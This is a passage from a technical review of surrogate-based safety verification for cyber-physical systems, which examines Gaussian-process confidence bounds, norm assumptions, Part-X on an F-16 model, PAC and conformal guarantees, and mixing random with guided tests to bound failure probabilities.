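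The verdict changes at a norm limit of 2.5 (0.25 divided by 0.1), because any function that matches all the results but fails at this point must have a norm of at least 2.5. The norm limit therefore excludes functions that dip below zero between the tests, as L does in the Lipschitz argument.

The test results give only a lower limit on the norm. Among all functions that pass through the tested values, the prediction has the smallest norm, so the true norm is at least as large. After the two tests in the braking example, that minimum is 1.42, but the true norm could be 1.5 or 1,000. As long as every test of SLOPING or ISOLATED returns 1, a process with m = 1 fits the data exactly with a norm of zero.

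Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. One describes the norm as a kind of energy that gives extra weight to high frequencies, but an engineer who knows a car's brakes does not know the frequency spectrum of its robustness value. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) again conclude that established engineering knowledge does not at present yield a reliable limit B on the norm. Choosing a very large B to be safe does not solve the problem, because nobody can say what counts as large, and an excessive B leaves safe systems undecided.

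### Functions outside the kernel's space

A function outside the kernel's space has an infinite norm, so no value of B is valid for it. SLOPING is such a function if the kernel is smooth. The Gaussian kernel's space, for example, contains only functions without corners, but SLOPING has a sharp point at the centre of the disc and a kink about 0.1 away, where the slope meets the plain. Fitting a separate process to each part of the minimum in SLOPING's formula would remove the kink but not the sharp point.

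Rougher kernels allow some functions with corners. Wenzel and colleagues list the norm of |x| between −1 and 1, a function with a single corner, under three Matérn kernels. The norm is 1.53 under the roughest kernel and infinite under the other two. With two inputs, even the roughest of the three excludes SLOPING, because SLOPING has a kink along an entire circle. ISOLATED is discontinuous, so it is outside the space of every continuous kernel.

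*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers membership in the space a mild assumption. For many kernels, the space contains a function that stays within any chosen distance ε of the true one. This does little to support a claim that failures are absent. SLOPING never falls below −0.0056, so a smooth function can stay within 0.006 of it everywhere and have no failures. If ε is small enough, the smooth function must also have the failure, but its norm grows without limit as ε shrinks.

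Even a kernel of the right type can have the wrong length scale. A Gaussian bump with length scale 1 has a finite norm only under Gaussian kernels with a length scale below 1.41. A tester who overestimated the length scale by half, at 1.5, would therefore have no valid norm bound B.

### Noise, minimisation and tuning

The theorem requires *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation R. Noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies. A deterministic simulator meets the requirement with R = 0. If the tester leaves chance events out of the inputs, R must be large enough to cover the variation they cause.

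Researchers have relaxed this premise more easily than the one about the norm. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) covers non-Gaussian noise, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) covers noise within known limits, and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the full process with an approximation that takes less computation. All three still assume a known limit on the norm.

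The tester must also find the lowest value of the combined bound over the whole input space. Ghosh and colleagues suggest either DIRECT, a gradient-free search method, or local searches from many random starting points. Both are adequate for choosing the next simulation, because missing the minimum only makes that test less useful. But if the tester is claiming that no counterexample exists, the missed point may be one. Even if every local search ends at a bound of 0.15 or more, a point that none of them reached may have a bound of −0.05.

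Proving that the lower bound is positive everywhere also requires showing that no counterexample exists, but this is easier than for the simulator itself because the tester has a formula for the bound and can evaluate it without running the simulator. With two or three inputs, the tester can derive a limit on the bound's slope and check the bound on a fine enough grid. With a hundred sensor readings, the grid would have far too many points to check.

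The theorem also assumes a kernel fixed in advance, but testers usually estimate its parameters from the same results they use to compute the bound. If the first few tests of SLOPING or ISOLATED all return 1, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the lower bound equals 1 everywhere. A tester who applied the theorem to this fitted kernel would declare a system that can fail verified after those few tests.

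Less extreme errors in the kernel also matter. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, which tunes equipment by trying only settings whose lower confidence bound indicates that they are safe. When they made the length scale four times too long, roughly one run in ten included an unsafe setting. (They report 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, which is inconsistent because an average cannot exceed the worst case.) A tester who wants to allow for kernel tuning could instead choose a range of kernels beforehand and require a positive lower bound under each. This requires a valid norm limit for at least one kernel in the range, and the tester must know which limit goes with which kernel.

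### Constants in place of β

Most software does not calculate β. Fiedler and colleagues found that published versions of SafeOpt set it to a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, and that every implementation they knew of used a similar shortcut, which voids the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it considers still use a fixed value. Without noise, setting β to 2 amounts to assuming a norm of at most 2.

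Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy results and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the function left the confidence band at one or more inputs in 27% of the data sets on average. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the band almost always held for some functions and usually failed for others. They sampled inputs from 0 to 1 but checked the band from −2 to 2, so many of the failures probably occurred far from any sampled input.

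They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with different choices of β or of the norm limit B used to calculate it. The last column shows the results for LoSBO, their own method, which uses a Lipschitz constant.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that tried an unsafe setting, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.6% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
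| Runs that could not start exploring | 1.9% | 3.2% | 30.4% | 68.3% | 0.02% |

An unsafe run in this experiment resembles a false absence claim because in both cases the lower bound is too high. With B = 2.5 and a target error rate of 1%, the actual rate on the worst function was more than 13%. The last row shows that even with the correct norm, the bounds were so wide in 30% of runs that SafeOpt could not move beyond its starting points. Doubling B raised that figure to 68%. A tester using such wide bounds would similarly be unable to confirm that many safe systems are safe.

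A constant β does no harm in falsification, because a simulation confirms every counterexample, so Ramezani and colleagues could use values below 1. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that such shortcuts can produce usefully cautious behaviour. But to claim that no failure exists, a tester must recalculate the lower bounds with a β that satisfies the theorem.

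### Calculating β or avoiding it

One reply to this criticism is to calculate β properly. Fiedler and colleagues use a formula based on a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, which for a single margin is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

K is the table of kernel values between the tested points, I is the identity matrix and λ is the noise variance that the tester enters into the Gaussian process. A computer can directly evaluate every term except B, so valid bounds are not too complicated to compute given B. The formula gave no unsafe runs with the correct B, but it produced the 13.4% in the table when B was too small.

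LoSBO does not need B. It uses the surrogate only to choose promising settings and relies on the Lipschitz constant L to decide which ones are safe, so a bad surrogate can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. For their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues obtained L by measuring the steepest slope of the known function on a fine grid and adding 10%. A tester with an unknown simulator cannot do that. LoSBO's approach would also work for absence claims, but the proof would then rest on the Lipschitz argument alone.

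### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers try to estimate B. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates random functions that fit the results so far, averages their norms and adds a margin for sampling error to get B. In an example with a true norm of 1, this gave a B of 5.71 after 5 tests, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

Their guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. They acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, the tests are few and the random functions vary too little. A system with a narrow hidden failure has a very large norm, so the assumption is least reliable in the case that matters most for a claim that no failure exists.

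Tokmak and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the true norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, the tester can sort 1,000 random norms, discard roughly the 75 largest and use the next one as B. With 99% confidence, the probability that B is at least as large as the true norm is at least 90%. The 1% error rate they allow for noise lowers the guarantee to about 89%.

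In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimated norm was too low only twice. However, Tokmak and colleagues built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, from randomly placed kernel functions with random weights, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions. They concede that their assumption imposes a prior on the true function and that the method is therefore essentially Bayesian.

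Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random functions. They run noise-free tests on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the prediction on each grid and extrapolate the trend. The method works only if the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. One of their two algorithms is meant to estimate the norm itself, and the other is meant to give an upper limit on it. They say that the second always gave an upper limit in the cases with a known norm, but for sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel it returned 4.49873 when the true value was 4.49880. The error is tiny, but it shows that the algorithm doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

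Wenzel and colleagues also applied the first algorithm to a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. It estimated a norm of 46, and the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 grid points where it was checked. This is good evidence that the method works for ordinary functions with few inputs. They call its use of finitely many tests partly heuristic, and say that the need for dense grids limits it to low dimensions. The method does not yet cover the Gaussian kernel.

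They argue that a function outside the kernel's space is easy to detect because the calculated norms keep growing as the grid gets finer. This check would usually miss ISOLATED. Their largest two-dimensional grid has 81 × 81 = 6,561 points, and the chance that any of them falls in a randomly placed disc of area 10^−6 is at most about 0.7%. If none does, every result is 1, and the calculated norms settle down as they would for a constant function.

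### A probability over functions

A Bayesian tester can avoid assuming a norm limit by treating the robustness value as a random function. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) notes that this approach assumes the function is drawn from the Gaussian-process prior, an assumption that bounds like those of Ghosh and colleagues do not make. The Bayesian interval can be right on average over the prior and still be wrong for the system under test.

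For a prediction of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bayesian probability of a failure at that point is 0.6%, but a claim of absence needs the probability that no point fails. To cover a grid of 10,000 points with 95% probability, the simplest method divides the permitted 5% equally among them, which requires a β of about 4.4. The lower bound at this point is then −0.19, so the tester cannot decide whether it fails. This method is overcautious because results at neighbouring points are closely related, but it also ignores everything between the grid points.

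Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, instead generate many random functions that fit the data and use their lowest and highest values at each grid point as bounds. In an example with 1,000 grid points, their first theorem required 21,338 random functions for the bounds to contain the true function with 90% probability, at 99.9% confidence. A refined version needed 674 in its final round and 1,877 in total. The method needs no norm limit and can handle jumps if the random functions include them. Its guarantee depends on the true function coming from the same distribution as the random ones.

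A tester cannot use the Gaussian-process prior to justify a bound on the function's norm. With the usual kernels, a function drawn from the prior has infinite norm under the same kernel with probability 1. A tester who believes the prior must therefore reject the theorem's premise that the norm is bounded, even though the Bayesian and norm-based guarantees use the same predictions and standard deviations.

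The prior matters most for isolated failures. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel gives a jump like the one in ISOLATED zero probability, so only an observed failure could make the tester suspect one. If the prior does allow for such a disc at an unknown location, the tester learns almost nothing about whether one exists from 3,000 clean tests, wherever they were placed, just as with random testing.

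## Probabilities reported after a search finds nothing

Several methods report a percentage when a search finds no failure. These percentages are not comparable, because each method treats something different as random: the choice of tests, the unknown function, or the disturbances that affect a real machine. Few of these percentages give the probability that no counterexample exists, even when their descriptions suggest that they do.

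### Labelling regions as safe or failing

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, divide the input space into regions and fit a separate Gaussian process in each. Their method works as follows, with the settings they used for a simulated F-16 fighter:

1. In each unlabelled region, make sure there are at least 30 spread-out tests, then add ten chosen by expected improvement.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. At 500 random points in the region, compute the prediction minus and plus 1.96 standard deviations, and record the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Do this 20 times and average.
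3. Label the region safe if the averaged lower bound is clearly positive, and failing if the averaged upper bound is clearly negative. Otherwise leave it undecided and cut it in half along a randomly chosen input.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out. Labelled regions still receive some tests, mainly where the surrogate considers failure most likely, and lose their label if the new results contradict it.

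Fitting a separate process to each region, with its own kernel parameters, helps when the robustness value is flat in one place and steep in another. But the "safe" label relies on a fixed multiplier of 1.96, which gives no guarantee without a limit on the function's norm. Part-X also checks the lower bound only at random points and averages the minima, so it can miss a narrow dip even in its own surrogate.

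The main output is an estimate of the failure volume, calculated from the regions where the surrogates predict a failure. The estimates came within 4% of those from random sampling on three standard mathematical functions, each negative on between 8% and 41% of its area, but the volume of rare failures is harder to estimate.

### The F-16 near its limit

The F-16 model includes a ground-avoidance system that must keep the aircraft above the ground for 15 seconds. The inputs are the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and the robustness value is the lowest altitude in feet. Pedrielli and colleagues varied the starting altitude between experiments, which let them control how rare the failures were. At each altitude they ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with uniform random sampling.

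The paper reports 250,000 random samples without making clear whether that is the total or the number per run. Its results show that it must be the total, so each of the 50 random runs used 5,000 samples, the same budget as Part-X. At 2,338.2 feet, six of the 50 runs found a failure, and the average and spread of the estimates are consistent with one failure in each of those six. If each run had used 250,000 samples, those estimates would require an input space more than 100 times as large as the one the paper describes.

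The table converts their volumes, which they give in cubic radians, to shares of the input space. (The angle ranges as printed would fit 2,000 random samples per run even better. That would multiply all the shares below, and the zero-failure bound, by 2.5, but would not change how they compare.)

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a failure | Random runs that found one | Failure volume per million, Part-X | Failure volume per million, random | Lowest altitude found by Part-X (feet) |
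|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21,300 | 21,000 | −38.46 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | 151 | 72 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 129 | 24 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 103 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 11.62 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.68 |

Part-X was clearly better than random sampling at finding failures. At 2,338.4 feet, 4 of its 50 runs found failures that 250,000 random samples missed. A tester who made only one Part-X run would probably have found none.

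Neither method found a failure at 2,338.5 feet. By the zero-failure formula, 250,000 random samples without a failure limit the failure volume to 12 per million with 95% confidence. Part-X estimated 95 per million, eight times that limit. If its estimate were right, the random samples should have contained about 24 failures. At 2,338.0 and 2,338.2 feet, where random sampling did find failures, the Part-X estimates were also two and five times as high as those from random sampling.

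Pedrielli and colleagues give an interval for each estimate. At 2,338.5 feet the interval is 0 to 272 per million, and they regard an interval that includes zero as inconclusive. But each interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the 50 estimates, so it shows how much the runs differ from each other but not how far they may all be from the true value. The interval at 2,338.0 feet also includes zero, even though 35 runs found a counterexample there.

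The surrogates' uncertainty seems to have almost no effect on these numbers. Part-X calculates the failure volume from the median prediction and from the 95% and 99% quantiles, and all three give the same result to the printed precision. The surrogates apparently predict failures outright at some untested points where simulation would show none.

The last column gives better evidence about whether failures occur at a starting altitude of 2,338.5 feet. The lowest altitude found rises by about one foot for every extra foot of starting altitude, so failures probably stop at a starting altitude near 2,338.45 feet. This extrapolation assumes that no separate failure lies elsewhere in the input space, so it supports the absence of failures at 2,338.5 feet but does not prove it.

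Pedrielli and colleagues suggest interpreting the failure volume as "the probability that a falsifying input exists", but these are different quantities. At 2,300 feet the failure volume is about 2%, but a failing input certainly exists, since every run found one. In the journal version, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023) again tell practitioners that the method computes the probability that undiscovered failures may exist. A tester who read the figure of 95 per million at 2,338.5 feet that way would be almost certain that the aircraft is safe, even though the figure overestimates the failure volume and does not measure the probability that a failing input exists.

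### The premises of the Part-X proof

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a bound on how much failing volume Part-X can wrongly label safe. For one region with n tests, the bound uses

δ = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where α is the tolerated error rate and P is the weight given to the label in advance. It comes from a 1999 theorem by McAllester in which δ limits the share of the region that the label gets wrong. With α = 5%, P = 1/2 and 40 tests, δ is 30%. If the 40 tests were random and all passed, the zero-failure formula would give a much tighter limit of 7.2%.

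McAllester's theorem assumes n independent random draws. Part-X deliberately spreads out its initial points and chooses some of the others by expected improvement, which depends on earlier results. The theorem also requires the tester to fix P before seeing the data, but the proof takes P from the Gaussian process after the tests. The formula therefore does not apply to Part-X as written.

To cover several regions, the proof treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. But when a region is split, both halves keep tests that a single surrogate chose before the split, so results in one half influenced where the tests in the other half went. Even if the regions were independent, the guaranteed probability would fall quickly as regions were added, to 2.8% for ten regions with δ = 30%. The intervals reported for the F-16 do not use this bound.

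The proof also assumes that the kernel parameters are known, but Part-X estimates them from the results. In ISOLATED, the first 40 results would almost certainly be identical, so the estimated variance would be zero and Part-X would label the entire square safe. In SLOPING, 40 random points would all miss the slope about 27% of the time, and Part-X would then label the square safe for the same reason. Later tests could correct the label only if one of them reached the slope. The proof also requires the first surrogate to pass *cross-validation*, a check in which it predicts each result from the others, but it would pass perfectly if the results were identical.

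### Sampling the surrogate for negative values

Zhang and Arcaini (2021), in *Gaussian Process-Based Confidence Estimation for Hybrid System Falsification*, propose a confidence measure that can be added to any falsification method. After an unsuccessful search, the tester fits a Gaussian process to all the results and looks for points where it predicts low values. The confidence is the probability, under the fitted process, that the function is positive at all of these points.

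After two tests in the earlier braking example, the process gave a 22% chance of failure at 40 mph and 7% at 0 mph. If those two speeds were the chosen points, the confidence would be between about 70% and 78%, depending on how closely the two values are related. More passing tests near 40 mph would raise the confidence.

This probability is taken over functions, so it is the right kind of number for a claim that no counterexample exists. However, a function can be positive at every chosen point and negative somewhere else. Even if the Gaussian process correctly describes the tester's uncertainty, the reported probability is therefore only an upper bound on the probability that no counterexample exists. The search for low predictions is meant to keep the difference small.

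A larger error can come from the kernel. *Active Sampling for Constrained Simulation-based Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, a 2017 paper on Gaussian-process verification, calculates the probability of passing at a single point and notes that it depends on the kernel parameters. If these are unknown, the correct probability is an average over their possible values. A tester who uses only the best-fitting values will usually be overconfident. In ISOLATED, the same zero variance would give a confidence of 100%.

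Zhang and Arcaini use their measure to compare the confidence that different falsification algorithms reach when they find nothing, and how much that confidence varies between repeated runs. The measure suits this purpose because the same modelling errors affect all the algorithms. *A Robustness-Based Confidence Measure for Hybrid System Falsification*, a later paper by Takisaka, Zhang and colleagues, instead scores how widely a search has explored the input space and how thoroughly it has examined areas with low robustness. This score can help a tester decide whether to continue, but good coverage has no fixed relation to the probability that a failure remains.

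### From a simulated minimum to a real machine

Another use of a guided search is to predict how a physical machine will behave. Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, start by searching a deterministic simulator for its lowest robustness value, h*. They then compare simulated and real runs to find a limit ε that the difference between them stays within, except with probability λ. If the robustness value changes by at most L per unit of difference, the real value is at least

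h* − Lε

with probability at least 1 − λ. When h* is at least Lε, the real machine therefore meets the requirement with that probability under every test condition.

They applied this to a Segway that had to drive towards one goal, switch to another and never tilt by 0.7 radians or more. A test condition consisted of two goal cells in a 5-by-5 grid and a switching time between 0 and 10 seconds. From 300 pairs of simulated and real runs, they estimated that the difference stayed within 0.125 with a probability of at least 95%. A search of 300 simulations found a lowest margin of 0.225, reached after about 125 simulations. Since 0.225 exceeds 0.125, they concluded that the Segway satisfies the requirement with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the goals and switching time.

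The 95% accounts for random differences between the Segway and its simulator, but not for the possibility that the search missed a lower value. Akella and colleagues assume that 0.225 is the true minimum because Bull proved that expected improvement converges, but that proof does not guarantee that the search finds the minimum within 300 simulations. The grid allows 625 pairs of goals, so the search left more than half of them untried. Their Lipschitz constant does not bound the margin for the untried pairs, because it limits how much the margin changes with the Segway's movement, not with the goals.

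The value of λ is also uncertain. If 15 of the 300 pairs (5%) had exceeded the limit, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence. The theorem also requires the limit to hold with the stated probability for each condition separately, but the data combine many conditions, and one group of goals could be much harder to simulate than the rest.

The units are also a problem. Akella and colleagues print their measure of difference as a weighted sum of squares. If they used it without taking a square root, a value of 0.125 would allow a tilt error of about 0.35 radians, which is more than the margin of 0.225, so the conclusion would not follow.

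As a check on hardware, the real Segway stayed within the limits in all seven runs under the worst condition found. This is reassuring, but from these runs alone we can conclude only that the failure probability under that condition is at most 35%, at 95% confidence.

*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses a version of Bayesian optimisation that returns a bound on the minimum with a stated tolerance and probability. It uses the same method to search for the largest difference between simulator and machine. This is better than treating the best result so far as the minimum, but any such bound still needs an assumption about how the function behaves between the tested points.

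### A network with a PAC guarantee

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, combine a surrogate with random sampling. They test driving software in a detailed simulator and require a distance of at least 0.1 metres to other road users. Their inputs include speeds, distances and eight weather settings. The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to predict the smallest distance in each drive.
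2. Compare the network with the simulator on a random sample of conditions. Call the largest error λ (unrelated to the λ of Akella and colleagues).
3. Use a verification program to prove that the network's prediction minus λ is at least 0.1 metres at every point of the input space.
4. Conclude that the software keeps the required distance under all but a small share of conditions.

Step 3 is possible because the network, unlike the simulator, is a known formula. Step 2 is the weakest step because λ comes from a sample and so limits the error only for most conditions. The conclusion in step 4 therefore also holds only for most conditions.

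Li and colleagues give an example of the resulting claim: with 99.9% confidence, the software avoids collisions with a probability of at least 99% in an emergency-braking scenario. The 99% is the share of conditions in which the software avoids a collision, weighted by how often the tester's distribution produces them. The 99.9% accounts for the chance that the random sample was unrepresentative.

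A tester can support the same sentence without a network. By the zero-failure formula, 688 random tests without a collision are enough, since 0.99^688 is just under 0.1%. Li and colleagues use a general formula,

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1),

with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, which requires K = 1,582 samples. If all 1,582 passed, the zero-failure formula would support a stronger claim of 99.56% at the same confidence.

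The difference between 688 and 1,582 comes from the formula, not from the network. The largest error in a fresh sample of K conditions is an upper bound on the error in less than 99% of conditions only if all K draws miss the worst 1%. This happens with probability 0.99^K, so 688 samples would also be enough for step 2. Using the network doesn't reduce the number of tests, but it doesn't have to increase it either.

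The method can, however, fail to verify a system that passes every random test. In one emergency-braking case, λ was 6.87 metres. The verifier found a point where the network predicted a gap of 5.49 metres. Subtracting λ gave −1.38 metres, so the method could not verify the case, but this does not show that a collision would occur. The method verified three of the ten cases that Li and colleagues examined.

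The guarantee requires the sample in step 2 to be independent of the training data, because a network can closely fit the conditions it was trained on and still be wrong elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained on 900 initial samples, then added 40 random and 10 extreme ones in each of ten rounds, but they do not specify a separate sample for measuring the final error. If they reused the training data, the formula would not apply, for the same reason that tests used to guide a repair cannot measure how well the repair works.

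They also discarded some results. In a scenario where the car follows a pedestrian, one of 3,000 runs had an abnormally large error because the car had stopped in the road for no apparent reason. Without that run, a retrained network's error fell from 13.44 to 0.71 metres, and the case passed verification. Discarding a run after seeing it invalidates the simple formula. To allow for an occasional odd result, a tester could instead decide in advance to ignore the largest error in a fresh sample. With 3,000 samples, the second-largest error would still be an upper bound on the error in all but 0.31% of conditions, at 99.9% confidence.

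Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, criticise PAC guarantees because their confidence is not based on a probability measure on the system itself. The criticism is accurate, but it doesn't weaken a claim that failures are rare, which needs only a known error rate. The alternative method from Skovbekk and colleagues gives probabilities for the system's possible trajectories, but it requires the unknown dynamics to have a bounded RKHS norm.

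### What the network adds to 688 tests

Because the network is trained on the size of every result, the tester can use it to see where problems may lie. Li and colleagues divided the ranges of two inputs into 20 intervals each and used the verifier to find the network's lowest prediction in each of the 400 cells while the other inputs varied freely. In a scenario where another car cuts in, the map showed more danger when that car was slow and the initial distance was short. It also showed that no choice of the two distance settings alone could make the scenario safe for every speed.

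These maps show the network's predictions without subtracting λ, so the PAC guarantee does not cover a cell marked safe. Even with λ subtracted, the permitted 1% of exceptions could all lie close together, so under a uniform distribution the map could be entirely wrong in four of its 400 equal cells. A developer can use the map to decide where to test next, but it does not guarantee that any particular cell is safe.

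Large prediction errors can also reveal faults that are not safety violations. In a scenario where a car enters a junction while another runs a red light, 26 of 3,000 runs were abnormal, and Li and colleagues traced them to the same unexplained stopping. A car that stops far from everyone else gets an excellent robustness value, so a search for collisions would avoid such runs and a count of failures would record them as passes.

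The verifier can also help with falsification. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a neural network or a decision tree on simulation results, then uses network verification tools, among others, to find inputs that violate the requirement. It reports finding several counterexamples that are hard to find by other means. Like other surrogate-guided falsification, this method does not require a bound on the surrogate's error.

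Using the network cannot turn the PAC guarantee into a claim that no counterexamples exist. In ISOLATED, a network that always predicts 1 would almost certainly have no error on 1,582 random samples. The verifier would then correctly prove that the prediction is positive everywhere. The final statement, that at least 99% of conditions are safe, would still be true, but the disc would remain undetected among the exceptions to the error bound.

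### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is another way to bound a surrogate's error from a random sample. The tester fits the surrogate first, then measures its errors on fresh random tests. If there are 99 fresh tests, the error on the next random condition is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, apart from ties. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the largest of the first 99. This requires no assumption about the shape of the function or the quality of the surrogate, although a poor surrogate makes the bound wider.

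The method's 99% is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, which is why it takes far fewer tests than the 688 above. For a particular sample of 99, there is up to a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the largest error covers less than 99% of conditions. A tester who wants 99% coverage with 99.9% confidence needs 688 tests with this method too.

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use this approach to bound the probability that a system meets its requirement. The user supplies the distribution of conditions, so the result is a failure probability if that distribution matches actual use. They then use Gaussian processes to refine the analysis and give separate guarantees for parts of the input space. Pedrielli and colleagues describe a closely related method that discards, keeps or splits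 each region according to its predicted highest and lowest values. They consider it a drawback that this method depends on a sampling distribution chosen in advance, because the choice can affect performance. However, that distribution also gives the percentage in a probability claim a definite meaning.

Later work has tried to relax the requirement that conditions in use follow the same distribution as the tests. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several methods designed for cases where the two distributions differ. It also lists a later version of the surrogate method, which includes a comparison with risk-aware verification.

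Separate guarantees for each region are more informative than a single average, but they require more data. If a tester divided the input space into 64 regions and wanted 99% coverage with 99.9% confidence in each one, they would need 688 fresh tests per region, or 44,032 in total. For the 99.9% to apply to all 64 regions at once, the simplest correction divides the permitted error of 0.1% by 64, which raises the requirement to 1,102 tests per region, or 70,528 in total. Each region could still contain a counterexample.

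## Combining random tests with a surrogate

A tester can use a surrogate and still claim that failures are rare, as long as random draws from the operational distribution supply the evidence. The surrogate can choose some of the tests, shape the distribution that all the tests are drawn from, or predict results that the tester then corrects using a random sample. The same reasoning applies when the surrogate is a whole simulator and the system under test is a real car or robot.

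### Reserving a share of random tests

Before each test, the tester flips a weighted coin. With probability a, the test is a fresh draw from the operational distribution. Otherwise, the tester uses the search to choose the test, based on all the earlier results.

Let p be the failure probability. Whatever the search does, the next test fails with probability at least ap, because the random draws alone contribute that much. It therefore passes with probability at most 1 − ap. This is true after any sequence of earlier results, so the limits multiply, and n tests all pass with probability at most (1 − ap)^n, which is no more than e^(−apn). Rejecting every p for which e^(−apn) is below the tolerated error rate δ leaves

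p ≤ ln(1/δ) / (an).

If 10,000 tests with a = 0.5 produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is about 6 in 10,000. It would be 3 in 10,000 if all the tests were random.

| Random share a | Guided tests in 10,000, on average | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
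| 0.1 | 9,000 | 30 in 10,000 |

The guided tests do not tighten the bound, because the derivation allows for the worst case, in which the search never picks a counterexample. The tester could ignore the guided tests and apply the zero-failure formula to the random tests alone. With 5,000 random tests, that also gives a bound of 6 in 10,000.

If the bound on the failure probability counts only the random tests, it can still be reported when the guided search finds a counterexample. For example, if a guided test finds a counterexample but all 5,000 random tests pass, the tester can report both that a counterexample exists and that the failure probability is at most 6 in 10,000. If the system is then repaired, the count of random tests would start again from zero.

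The search can use results from the random tests, but those tests must be drawn independently of the search. If a tester uses the surrogate to skip random draws that look harmless, the bound is no longer valid, because the skipped conditions may include failures that the surrogate does not predict.

A random share of 0.9 is often a good compromise. Out of 10,000 tests, it leaves 1,000 for the guided search, which should be plenty for SLOPING, where the search needed roughly 70 simulations by the earlier estimate. The bound is only a tenth weaker than if all the tests were random, and 10,000 random tests would find the failure in SLOPING only 1% of the time. In ISOLATED, the chance of finding the failure is at most about 1% however the tester divides the tests.

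### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes use of the guided tests too. The tester fits a surrogate to some initial simulations, uses it to construct a distribution that favours predicted failures, and draws new tests from that distribution. Let g(x) be the density of the operational distribution at x and q(x) the density of the new one. The estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ, with w(x) = g(x)/q(x),

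where yᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. If the new distribution makes a condition 100 times as likely as it is in use, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if q is positive at every counterexample that can occur in use.

Suppose a search of SLOPING has narrowed the failure to a square of area 10^−4. The tester draws 1,000 tests uniformly from that square. The failure disc fills 1% of the square, so about ten tests fail, each with a weight of 10^−4. The estimate is 10 × 10^−4 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Random testing over the whole input space would need about 10 million simulations to produce ten failures.

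The weights also show how much each failure adds to an estimate of the failure probability. In the truck-planner study, the collisions that adaptive stress testing found were so improbable that they would add almost nothing.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a model to predict the probability that an agent fails from given initial conditions. Because a good agent rarely fails, the model learned partly from data gathered while the agent was still in training. In two experiments, a search guided by the model needed 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples to find failures than random testing did. The model could also guide an estimate of the agent's overall failure probability.

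### A small, stable and wrong estimate

Suppose that SLOPING has a second failure region, isolated like the one in ISOLATED but with an area of 10^−4. The search never tested a point inside it, so the surrogate predicts no failure there. All 1,000 new tests come from the small square around the first region, so the estimate is still about one in a million, while the true failure probability is 101 in a million.

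The tester cannot detect the error from the data. If the tester repeats the 1,000 tests, the estimate will again be close to one in a million. The usual standard error will also be small, because it measures only how much the weighted results vary among the tests run.

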